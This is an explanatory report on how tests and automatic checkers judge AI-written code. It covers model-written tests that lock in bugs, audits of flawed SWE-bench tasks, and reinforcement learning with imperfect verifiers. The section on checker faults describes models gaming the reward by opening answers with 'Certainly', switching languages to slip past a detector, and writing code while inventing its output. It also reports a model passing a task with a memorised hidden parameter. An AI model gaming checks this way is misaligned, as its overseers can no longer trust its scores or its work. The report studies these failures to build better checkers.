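A company that changes its payroll program to follow a new tax law will probably write tests rather than a formal specification. Each test needs an input, such as a monthly salary of £3,000, and the right answer, such as £390 in tax. A computer can generate any number of salaries, but someone who knows the law has to supply the tax on each. Software researchers call this the *oracle problem*, an *oracle* being whatever supplies the right answer.

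Language models now write many tests, including the expected answers, which they can work out from a description of what the program should do or from what the existing code does. Tests based on the code, like specifications based on it, can reveal later changes in behaviour, but they can also record an existing bug as correct and then fail when somebody fixes it. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a research review, found that 75% of the approaches that use a model to generate oracles show it the program under test.

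### Tests that record a bug

The Java function `StringUtils.equals` should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents, even if the program stores them as different types. One version wrongly returned "false" for two copies of "abc" stored as different types. A model given this code wrote a test requiring "false". When given only a description of the function, it wrote a test requiring "true", which exposed the bug.

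The example comes from *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), in which Zhao, Zhou and Cohen had 11 models write tests for 318 Java methods with real bugs, then ran every test on both the buggy method and its corrected version. Most tests gave the same result on both. The table shows the average share of tests that gave different results.

| What the model saw | Tests that required the buggy behaviour | Tests that exposed the bug |
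|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code and a description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Corrected code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

A model wrote the descriptions from the buggy code, so some probably repeated the bug. Even so, tests based only on the description exposed bugs in an average of 73 methods, compared with 45 for tests based on the buggy code. Adding the description without removing the code helped much less. Tests based only on the method's name, parameters and surroundings exposed bugs in 55 methods, so giving a model the buggy code was worse than giving it none of the method's code.

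Better models than the ones tested, which date from 2024 and 2025, may not avoid the problem. The models that wrote the most bug-exposing tests when given corrected code also tended to write the most tests requiring the buggy behaviour when given buggy code (a correlation of 0.90). A model that is good at working out what code does can also work out exactly what faulty code does.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied what happens when a developer accepts LLM-generated tests without checking them. They planted small faults in 145 past pull requests to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python libraries. They kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed but at least one model-written test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version.

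| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposes the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Requires the faulty behaviour | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both versions | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Test generators usually keep only tests that pass on the current code. If that code has a fault, this discards every test that exposes it. Of the remaining tests, 21% for SciPy, 11% for Qiskit and 29% for pandas require the faulty behaviour.

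Charoosaei and colleagues also carried the faults and their tests forward through each project's later pull requests, and 83–91% of the tests still required the faulty behaviour at the end. The developers' own later tests would have caught the fault in 36% of SciPy cases, but only 6% of Qiskit cases and 8% of pandas cases.

The developers' existing tests also missed faults. Of the planted faults that at least one test could detect, the existing tests caught 78% in SciPy, 74% in Qiskit and 21% in pandas. These figures probably understate how good the test suites are overall, because the researchers chose pull requests whose new code the existing tests did not fully run.

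### Tests written from a description

A model that writes tests from a problem description avoids copying the code's mistakes, but it has to work out the expected output itself. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) describes a model that writes tests for programming-contest problems. On one collection of problems, the researchers could compare 1,039 of its tests with a trusted solution. The expected output was right in 75.6% of them and wrong in the other 254 or so. Only 134 of the correct tests exposed an error in the program being tested. When a program fails one of these tests, somebody may have to check whether the program or the test is wrong.

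Voting among candidate answers can remove some errors. *X-Coder* (2026), which presents a collection of model-written programming tasks, reports a human audit of 150 of them. After voting, 12.7% still had wrong test answers. A single formatting problem that left the expected output empty caused 94% of those, and a simple filter can remove them. Plausible but wrong answers are much harder to filter out.

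People may also find such answers hard to notice. Suppose a function should return "true" if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A model wrote an assertion requiring that, whenever the function returns "true", the list contain two *unequal* values closer together than the threshold. This is too strong because it rejects the correct result, "true", for the list 3, 3 and a threshold of 1, where the two numbers are zero apart. It is also too weak because it requires nothing when the function returns "false", so a function that always returns "false" would pass.

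*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers saw short functions with model-written assertions and judged whether each assertion was correct. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. They were about equally confident in both cases. Plain English explanations did not improve their accuracy overall, and poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation did.

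These assertions had to hold for every input, so they were harder to judge than a single example. A payroll expert might easily notice that £390 is the wrong tax on £3,000. But the result is discouraging for any plan in which models write the checks and programmers merely approve them.

### What coverage leaves out

Developers often judge tests by *line coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Line coverage doesn't measure whether the expected answers are right. For example, the faulty `StringUtils.equals` test runs the line that contains the bug and then requires the wrong result.

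*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how often test inputs trigger a fault and how often the tests' expected answers catch it. Five models wrote programs for the tasks in four coding benchmarks and produced 73,785 faulty ones. The researchers set aside 43,272 whose faults almost any test would reveal, and kept 6,066 of the hardest to detect from the rest. Test suites chosen to run as many lines as possible made 32.9% of these programs produce a wrong output. Suites chosen to cover both outcomes of each decision in the code (branch coverage) did so for 38.9%. But the expected answers flagged only about 1–2% of the faults. In most of the remaining cases where a program gave a wrong output, the test still passed.

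These figures are for deliberately difficult faults, so they don't mean that tests miss 98% of ordinary bugs. They do show that finding an input that reveals a fault isn't enough to detect it. When Hamidi and colleagues hid the code and had models write the expected answers from the task description, detection improved by only about 6.6% on average.

A test that expects a wrong answer can raise coverage even when it fails, because a coverage tool can count the lines the test runs before failing. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), 623 of 14,320 model-written tests (4.4%) failed because their expected answers differed from the reference program's.

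Coverage is more informative for comparing models than for judging one test suite. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) analysed over 100,000 tests by the same 11 models. When the models saw correct code, those with higher average branch coverage also wrote tests that could detect more bugs (a correlation of 0.86). Among suites by a single model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. When the code contained a bug, which is the case that matters to someone deciding whether to trust a new program, coverage predicted bug detection poorly in both comparisons.

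Model-written tests can also catch more bugs than human-written tests with similar coverage. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compared model-written tests with general-purpose human ones on real Python bugs. The model-written tests had nearly the same coverage but four times the detection rate. They benefited from retrieved information about the project.

### Tests that experts had reviewed

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, takes problems from the histories of open-source Python projects. A model reads a report of a problem and changes the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes tests that the model cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and their tests, with three engineers on each problem, and chose 500 for a cleaner version called SWE-bench Verified.

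OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of 138 of the 500. These were problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4%, or 82 problems, had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

- In 49 problems, the tests required particular details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed.
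- In 26 problems, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One problem described a single bug in a function of the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests also covered two others.
- The remaining seven had various other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, so the share for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be flawed. These flaws remained after more than 5,000 individual expert reviews, which shows how much validation a set of tests can need.

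Choosing problems that a model failed also made the audit much better at finding false fails than false passes. If a test is so weak that wrong solutions pass, a model tends to pass it, so the problem is less likely to be in the sample. Such tests exist. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues report in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that UTBoost added model-written tests to SWE-bench and uncovered 92 wrong solutions.

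Tests that are too strict can favour a model that has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not specify. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

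This audit could also find false passes. The engineers thought that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had one main problem, which was that their tests checked too little of the requested feature. The figure from the agents' review was 4.1%. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be incomplete solutions that weak tests accepted, and others may come from the model guessing or remembering an unstated requirement.

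OpenAI conducted both audits itself, on benchmarks for which it reports scores, and a developer has some incentive to blame the test when its model fails. But the February audit's examples of strict tests are specific enough for others to check. OpenAI also said that contamination had inflated scores, which does not make its models look better.

### The same tests on easier and harder tasks

The share of accepted programs that are correct depends on both the test suite's error rates and the share of all attempts that are correct. Suppose a suite accepts 5% of wrong programs (its false-pass rate) and rejects 10% of correct ones (its false-fail rate). The table shows what happens to 1,000 attempts.

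| Right attempts | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |

In general, if p is the share of attempts that are right, a the false-pass rate and b the false-fail rate, the share of accepted programs that are right is

p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

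The tests in the last row are no worse than those in the first, but the task is harder. Wrong attempts outnumber right ones by 99 to 1, so even a small false-pass rate lets through more wrong programs than right ones. If a system keeps making independent attempts at this task and submits the first one that passes, the submission will be wrong about 85% of the time, even if the system isn't trying to exploit the tests.

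When 1% of attempts are right, the false-pass rate matters most. Eliminating false fails would raise the share of accepted programs that are right only from 15% to 17%. To reach 95%, the suite could accept at most about one in 2,100 wrong programs, roughly a hundredth of the original rate. Requiring programs to pass a second suite with the same error rates would raise the share to 77% if the two suites made their mistakes independently, but would help much less if both were based on the same misunderstanding.

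Running the tests on programs already known to be right or wrong gives an estimate of both error rates. *CodeContests+* (2025) did this for 10,166 contest problems, using up to 100 right and 100 wrong submissions for each. *AetherCode* (2025), another contest benchmark, reports that its tests correctly classify every submission its makers collected. But a model may make mistakes that appear in none of those submissions. *OJBench* (2025) found that every model's score fell as the researchers used more of the available tests, so smaller test suites had probably been accepting wrong programs.

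The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same as tasks get harder, but they might change. Wrong attempts at a hard problem could be obviously wrong and so easier to reject, or they could fail only in rare cases that the tests don't include.

### Would proofs be better judges?

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should require proofs because no finite set of tests can rule out a rare bug. If a program gives the wrong result on one input in 10,000, the chance that it passes all 1,000 randomly chosen tests is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 tests. A computer can run that many quickly, but something must supply the right answer for each one.

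One of their examples is a bug in Java's binary search that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. To find the middle position, the program added two positions and halved the sum. In an extremely long array, the sum was too large for the number format. Tests on shorter arrays would never reveal this, and neither would a proof that treated positions as ordinary whole numbers, which have no maximum size.

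The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 write Lean programs for VERINA's 189 tasks and for 153 tasks from another benchmark, VeriBench. If a program passed the tests, the model that wrote it had up to 50 attempts to prove that the program met the specification and, if those failed, up to 50 to prove that it didn't.

| Model and benchmark | Passed the tests | Proved right | Proved wrong | Undecided |
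|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, VERINA | 142 | 29 | 0 | 113 |
| GPT-5.1, VERINA | 136 | 35 | 0 | 101 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, VeriBench | 60 | 1 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.1, VeriBench | 44 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

The experiment confirmed no false passes. The researchers accept that most of the undecided programs are probably right, since the tasks are small. A benchmark that counted only proved programs as correct would have rejected 80% of the Opus programs that passed VERINA's tests. Such a score would mostly measure how well a model writes proofs, though newer models should leave fewer programs undecided. The results provide little evidence that tests misjudge programs of this kind.

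Amrollahi and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from six real bugs in SWE-bench's repositories that the projects' own tests had missed. One is in a SymPy function that lists *derangements*, which are rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. The function compared each rearrangement with the sorted list instead of the original, so when given 1, 0, it accepted 1, 0, even though nothing had moved. A one-line specification rules this out by requiring every accepted rearrangement to differ from the original at every position.

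However, the researchers wrote the specification after the bug was known, and an example test with the list 1, 0 would also have caught it. The specification is also deliberately incomplete, and a function that rejected every rearrangement would satisfy it. The six cases are the clearest of about twenty attempts. They show that short specifications (the median was 28 lines of Lean) can catch real bugs, but not that an expert would have thought of the right condition beforehand.

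The cost of writing specifications is less of an obstacle for a benchmark than for most software, because the same specifications can be used to check every model's attempts. Amrollahi and colleagues think people could write 100 specifications for SWE-bench problems by hand within current budgets. They acknowledge that programs that span many files or run several operations at once would require much better tools.

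Proofs would not fix most of the flaws that OpenAI's first audit found. In 75 of the 82 flawed problems, the tests required something that the description didn't ask for or that a correct solution didn't need. A formal specification that required a function called `get_annotation` would reject the same correct solutions as a test that required it. A proof also wouldn't show whether a model had reproduced the answer from its training data.

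Tests and proofs can help validate each other. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of contest problems, takes programs that have machine-checked proofs, runs them on generated inputs, and uses the outputs as the right answers for its tests. It averages 246 such tests per problem. It also checks each specification by creating wrong outputs and confirming that the specification rejects them. But if the specification misstates the problem, the tests may have wrong answers too.

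## How far can one expert-written checker be reused in reinforcement learning?

Laboratories use tests and other checkers to train models as well as to evaluate them. Training this way is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, and it can run a single checker on more outputs than an expert could read in a lifetime. But it also trains the model on the checker's mistakes.

### One training step

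Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out the loop behind a widely used version of the method, called GRPO:

1. The model receives a task, such as writing a sorting function, and makes several attempts at it. Each attempt is a *rollout*.
2. The checker scores each rollout, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This score is the *reward*.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
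4. It then adjusts the model so that rollouts with a positive result become more likely and those with a negative result become less likely.

The checker scores rollouts without anyone having to read them. Suppose two of eight rollouts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each fail gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

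### One task or a whole domain

If an expert spends 40 hours writing a checker and training uses it on a million rollouts, that is 0.14 seconds of expert time per rollout. If the expert instead spends two hours writing tests for one programming task, and the model attempts it 640 times (say, 64 times in each of ten training runs), that is about 11 seconds per rollout. Both are much less than the ten minutes an expert might take to read a rollout.

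The total hours differ much more. At 640 rollouts per task, a million rollouts would require about 1,560 tasks and 3,125 hours of test writing, 78 times as long as the single checker took. Running each task more often reduces the test-writing time per rollout, but adding tasks doesn't.

One checker can cover all sorting problems, because the same short program can check any output against any input. *RLVE* (2025), a collection of 400 training environments, includes sorting, multiplication and finding the shortest path through a network. An *environment* is the setting a model works in, such as a set of files, a simulated website or a problem generator. In the arithmetic experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), one checker scored 128,000 rollouts on 32,000 different sums in each full training run.

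In many domains, an expert has to contribute to each task even though the tasks share a checking program. A program that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal can mark any number of mathematics problems, but someone has to supply the answer to each one. Similarly, Lean's kernel can check a proof of any theorem once someone has stated the theorem.

On Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, people review each proposed problem before adding it to the benchmark, and Comparator then checks every submitted solution automatically. The problems mostly use definitions already in Mathlib, with perhaps a page of extra material, which limits how much there is to review. Solutions only have to be correct, so nobody needs to judge whether the code is readable. If reviewing a problem took three hours and it drew 500 submissions, the review would average about 22 seconds of expert time per submission. The leaderboard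 ranks systems and doesn't train them, but a laboratory could reuse reviewed statements for training in the same way, though each new problem would still need its own review.

Sharing a checker also spreads its faults. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a mathematics checker that accepts answers that are off by one when the right answer is 10,000 or more.

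### What laboratories pay

In a post for the research organization Epoch AI, Barber and Denain report on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training environments. Several said a task, including its checker, costs $200 to $2,000, and especially complex software tasks occasionally reach $20,000. At an assumed $100 an hour, $200 to $2,000 would pay for 2 to 20 hours of work, so the two hours in the example above is at the low end.

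Environments can cost much more than tasks. According to the newsletter SemiAnalysis, copies of websites often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. An environment like that can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment more often contains just one.

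The computing used to train a model on a task may cost as much as the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per task in one training run and $2,400 over five runs. Spread over those 320 rollouts, a $2,000 task costs $6.25 per rollout, compared with $7.50 for computing. Mechanize sells training tasks and uses the estimate to argue that laboratories should spend more on them. A laboratory running its own model may also pay less than $15 per million tokens. Still, the estimate suggests that a checker for a single task can be affordable even when an expert writes it by hand.

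Barber and Denain's interviewees worried more about quality than price. Their top criterion was resistance to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the checker's author intended. One founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". Another said that finding experts is not hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. This work counts as validation time (V) in the formula for checking costs, and each new task adds more of it.

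### Checkers written by models

Laboratories also have models build environments and tasks. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used an AI agent to create 1,827 environments for training its V3.2 model, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). For coding tasks, the company collected millions of problem reports from GitHub, along with the code changes that addressed them, and had another agent build environments in which the code could run. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which separate agents build the environment, write the tests and write the problem statement.

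*CUA-Gym* (2026) presents 32,112 tasks for models that operate a computer, each with a model-written scoring script. The tasks cost about 11 cents each in model fees, so even a $200 task from a human supplier costs about 1,800 times as much. *CrossEnv* (2026) reports 51,566 candidate tasks from 100 environments, and building those environments used about 4,000 tokens per candidate task.

Generating a candidate task for the *EnactToM* (2026) benchmark cost $0.74, but each accepted task cost $9.70 because only about one attempt in 13 passed the filters.

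The filters may also miss a bad checker. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains models to use graphical interfaces, requires each checker to reject the starting state and accept a reference solution. Suppose the task is to freeze the first row of a spreadsheet. A checker that accepts any change to the file would meet both requirements, but it would also pass a model that deleted the row. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a stage that stress-tests the checkers against the instructions and repairs them.

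*CrossEnv*'s checks on 100 finished tasks went a little further. Every reference solution received a full score, and in the cases tested, leaving out a required step prevented a full score. But these checks would not reveal whether the model had misunderstood the task when it wrote the reference solution.

Models can make a checker worse when they try to repair it. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of tests that models wrote to close gaps in coding tasks. In that audit, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

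### Random errors

Suppose a checker passes wrong answers at random with probability a and fails right answers at random with probability b. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − b, and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

With a perfect checker, the difference between the pass rates of correct and incorrect answers is 1. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested a checker that passes 10% of incorrect answers and fails 20% of correct ones, which reduces the difference to 0.7.

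Rad and colleagues predict that training still improves the model when this difference is above zero, but more slowly. They predict that the model drifts at zero and gets worse below it. Their experiments on Python tasks showed the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi report that false passes did more harm than false fails. When the difference was 0.3, the model's final score was 14.6 if most of the errors were false passes and 16.0 if most were false fails, compared with 20.8 for a clean checker. Training had a fixed length, so slower improvement meant a lower final score.

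Random errors do less damage in training than when someone relies on a single accepted program. In the earlier example, most of the programs the test suite accepted were wrong when only 1% of attempts were right. But a right program still had a 90% chance of being rewarded and a wrong one only 5%, so on average training favours right programs.

This depends on the errors being random. If the suite instead accepts the same 5% of wrong programs every time, those programs always earn a reward, so training will reinforce them too. The model produces these wrong programs about five times as often as right ones.

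Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report some of the best results for training with random errors. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open model, on short Python problems and sometimes inverted the test results for its whole group of rollouts on a problem. Without any inversions, the model scored 0.890 out of 1. With 20% of the groups inverted, the average score was within a percentage point of that. It was two points lower at 30% and fell substantially at 40%. The margin of error is wide, and the result at 20% is compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

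Inverting the results of 10% of individual rollouts appeared to do more harm than inverting the results of 10% of whole groups, although this comparison is based on only two runs. When a language model's predictions replaced real test results, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests.

Tolerance to random errors varies between models as well. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped the rewards for 30%.

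### Errors that a model can learn

Egashira and colleagues built faults into an otherwise perfect arithmetic checker to see what models would learn from them. With the fault-free checker, a model reached 85.6% accuracy. The percentages below are from Gupta and Joshi's review.

| Fault in the checker | What the models did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Stopped using the format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
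| Rejects right answers in English | One switched to Chinese, and another confused the language detector with repeated words | Slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Settled for approximate answers | Accuracy stopped improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Began with "Certainly" and mostly reasoned correctly | Accuracy stopped at 64.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Wrote code and made up its output | Accuracy fell to 0.6% |

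Most of the false fails here did little lasting harm because the models could avoid them and still get the sums right. A false pass does more lasting harm because once every rollout contains "Certainly", every rollout passes and the checker no longer rewards better arithmetic. The false pass for "Python" was worse because the habit that came with it made the answers wrong.

The outcome depended partly on how common the rewarded phrase was at the start and partly on whether answers containing it tended to be right. The false-pass rate before training predicted the outcome poorly. In one test, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. Egashira and colleagues then narrowed the fault so that the checker accepted errors on only one side. This reduced initial false passes, but the model ended up less accurate, probably because the checker now pushed all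 the model's answers in the same direction.

These faults are artificial, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies a natural one. Zhang trained small models on 250 tasks from a popular Python set, once with the original tests, about three per task, and once with a larger set averaging 105 per task. The weak tests raised the main model's training reward by 8.37 points, and in nearly half of the false passes he audited, the code was actually wrong. But on new tasks, the two versions of the model differed by only 0.20 points. The share of false passes did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes, so the model does not seem to have learned to exploit the tests. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps, and Zhang does not claim that the result would hold for larger models or longer training.

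Wrong answer keys can do more damage. Earlier studies reported that models learn nearly as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one of the datasets were right. After they removed these, a model trained only on wrong answers was 8–10% less accurate than one trained on right answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

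They also studied a more realistic case, in which people had written database queries to match questions in English. Of 600 examples, 372 (62%) contained errors. One researcher corrected each faulty example and another checked the correction. Models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. This is some of the clearest evidence that expert validation can improve the results of training.

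Gupta and Joshi argue that these studies disagree mostly because they involve different kinds of error. Random errors tend to average out, but an answer key that repeats the model's own mistakes rewards them every time. They also note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and that few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to the largest models, which might find faults in a checker that smaller ones miss.

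### Keeping a checker accurate

A checker that is accurate at the start of training can become unreliable as the model changes. When Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted approximate answers, its false-pass rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, though a rising reward would have looked like progress.

An expert can look for false passes by reading a random sample of accepted rollouts. If 100 are all correct, the share of false passes among accepted rollouts is probably below 3% (with 95% confidence). This holds whether the checker has accepted a thousand rollouts or a million, so the sample doesn't need to grow with the run. Reading 100 rollouts at each of ten points during training, at five minutes per rollout, would take an expert 83 hours. That is about twice the 40 hours spent writing the checker, but only 0.3 seconds per rollout in a run of a million.

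When each task has its own tests, the same approach takes far too much expert time. Reading 100 accepted rollouts for each of 1,560 tasks, even once, would take 13,000 hours, so the expert has to choose which tests to audit. Zhang did this before training, using only 16 solutions per task from the untrained model, by looking for solutions that passed the original tests but failed a larger set. This predicted quite well which tasks would produce false passes during training (a correlation of 0.80). According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false passes. However, Zhang's method requires a second, more thorough set of tests, which somebody has to write or generate.

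Rejected rollouts need auditing too. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by rule-based mathematics checkers were correct. Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck some rejected answers during training. When they used its verdicts directly, average accuracy improved for only one of four models. When they instead used the verdicts to estimate the false-fail rate and adjusted the training updates for it, all four models improved by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the original checker.

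A fault in the checker is best repaired early. If every rollout already uses a shortcut, the repaired checker will fail them all, every rollout will score zero once the group's average is subtracted, and the model will have nothing to learn from. The laboratory might then have to go back to an earlier saved version. Occasional use of a reliable checker can prevent some of the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker at every tenth step, accuracy no longer stalled under the milder faults. To prevent the "python" collapse, they needed it at every second step. If the perfect checker were a human expert, using it that often would save little.

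Tasks also become less useful as the model improves. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to solve a new task at least 2–3% of the time, because it learns nothing from a task it always fails. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a laboratory may replace the task with a harder one. But a high pass rate can also mean that the model has found a flaw in the checker, so someone should check the passing rollouts before the task is replaced. A pass rate of zero may mean that the task is too hard or that the checker rejects every right answer. To test for this, one founder had another person solve the task without seeing the solution.

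Replacing a retired task takes almost no work in a domain like sorting, where a computer can generate longer lists for the same checker. For a task like filing a company's expense reports, someone has to devise a harder version and work out what counts as a correct result.

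## Do stronger optimizers need more complete specifications?

A flaw in a checker does no harm until a model produces an output that passes because of it, and a stronger model is more likely to produce such an output. A specification that was good enough for earlier models may therefore fail with stronger ones, and the expert who wrote it may have to keep adding conditions.

Suppose one attempt in 100,000 at a hard task is right, and one in 10,000 is wrong but passes the check. A system that makes ten attempts has about a 0.1% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes. With 10,000 attempts, that chance rises to 63%, while the chance of producing a right answer is only about 10%.

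As in the earlier test-suite example, more attempts don't change the probability that the first output to pass is right, but greater skill raises it. If a model got one attempt in 100 right and hit the flaw no more often than before, only about 1% of first passes would be wrong. A flaw therefore matters less as skill increases. It matters more when there is pressure towards a high score, as when a laboratory trains a model on the checker's verdicts or picks the highest-scoring of many candidates. A stronger system usually has both greater skill and more of this pressure, so the argument needs evidence as well as theory.

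### A score that leaves something out

A specification can do harm even when everything in it is right. Suppose an expert wants to divide 100 units among four goods and values each division at the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts. Returns diminish, so going from 1 unit of a good to 2 adds as much value as going from 20 to 40. The specification includes only the first three goods, and the score is the sum of their logarithms.

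| Units of each good | Specified score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 15, 15, 15, 55 | 8.12 | 12.13 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 9.66 | 12.88 |
| 30, 30, 30, 10 | 10.20 | 12.51 |
| 33, 33, 33, 1 | 10.49 | 10.49 |

At first the score and the true value rise together, because the fourth good has more units than it needs. Once the other goods pass 25 units each, the score keeps rising while the true value falls. When the fourth good has less than about six units, the expert is worse off than at the start. A weak optimizer that stopped at 25 or 30 units each would have helped. Someone who watched only the score would not notice when the true value began to fall.

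*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a system optimizes an objective that includes only some of them. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the system could raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute further and spending the freed resources on an included one.

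It isn't always bad for an omitted good to end at its minimum. If the expert valued the goods by adding up the units, every division of the 100 units would be worth the same, and leaving out the fourth good would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when the harm has no limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns can create these conditions. In their example, a system recommends content to users, and the designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these the objective included, optimizing it eventually did more harm than good.

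The result applies most directly to scores that can always go higher, such as speed or revenue, and less directly to a checker that only passes or fails an output. If the specification only required at least 25 units of each of the first three goods, a system would gain nothing by exceeding that amount. It could still take more from the fourth good, but it would have no incentive to.

### When a higher score can't make things worse

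Leaving something out of a specification is sometimes safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen, a higher-scoring choice of rooms is never worse for the owner. If it earns a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned.

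Skalse and colleagues call a score *hackable* if it ranks some pair of behaviours in the opposite order to the true value. They prove that if a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, the only unhackable scores are those that rank all behaviour exactly as the true value does and those that rate all behaviour equally. The result still holds when only nearly optimal behaviour, or only behaviour with very little randomness, is considered.

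Sorting shows why probabilities matter. Suppose there is one list to sort and three programs: one always returns the sorted list, one always returns an empty list, and one always returns an unsorted list. The checker passes the first two. It never ranks a worse program strictly above a better one, so the score is unhackable. Now add a program that returns the sorted list 60% of the time and an unsorted one otherwise. It passes 60% of the time, while the program that returns the empty list always passes and is never right. Once such programs are allowed, a single false pass is enough to make the score hackable. Language models choose their outputs with probabilities, so the second case applies to them.

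Skalse and colleagues show that a useful unhackable score exists for any finite set of behaviours that are not all alike, and that such a score can omit some distinctions. But the definition of "unhackable" rules out only a rise in the score that comes with a fall in true value, so with the three original programs, the empty list still gets full marks.

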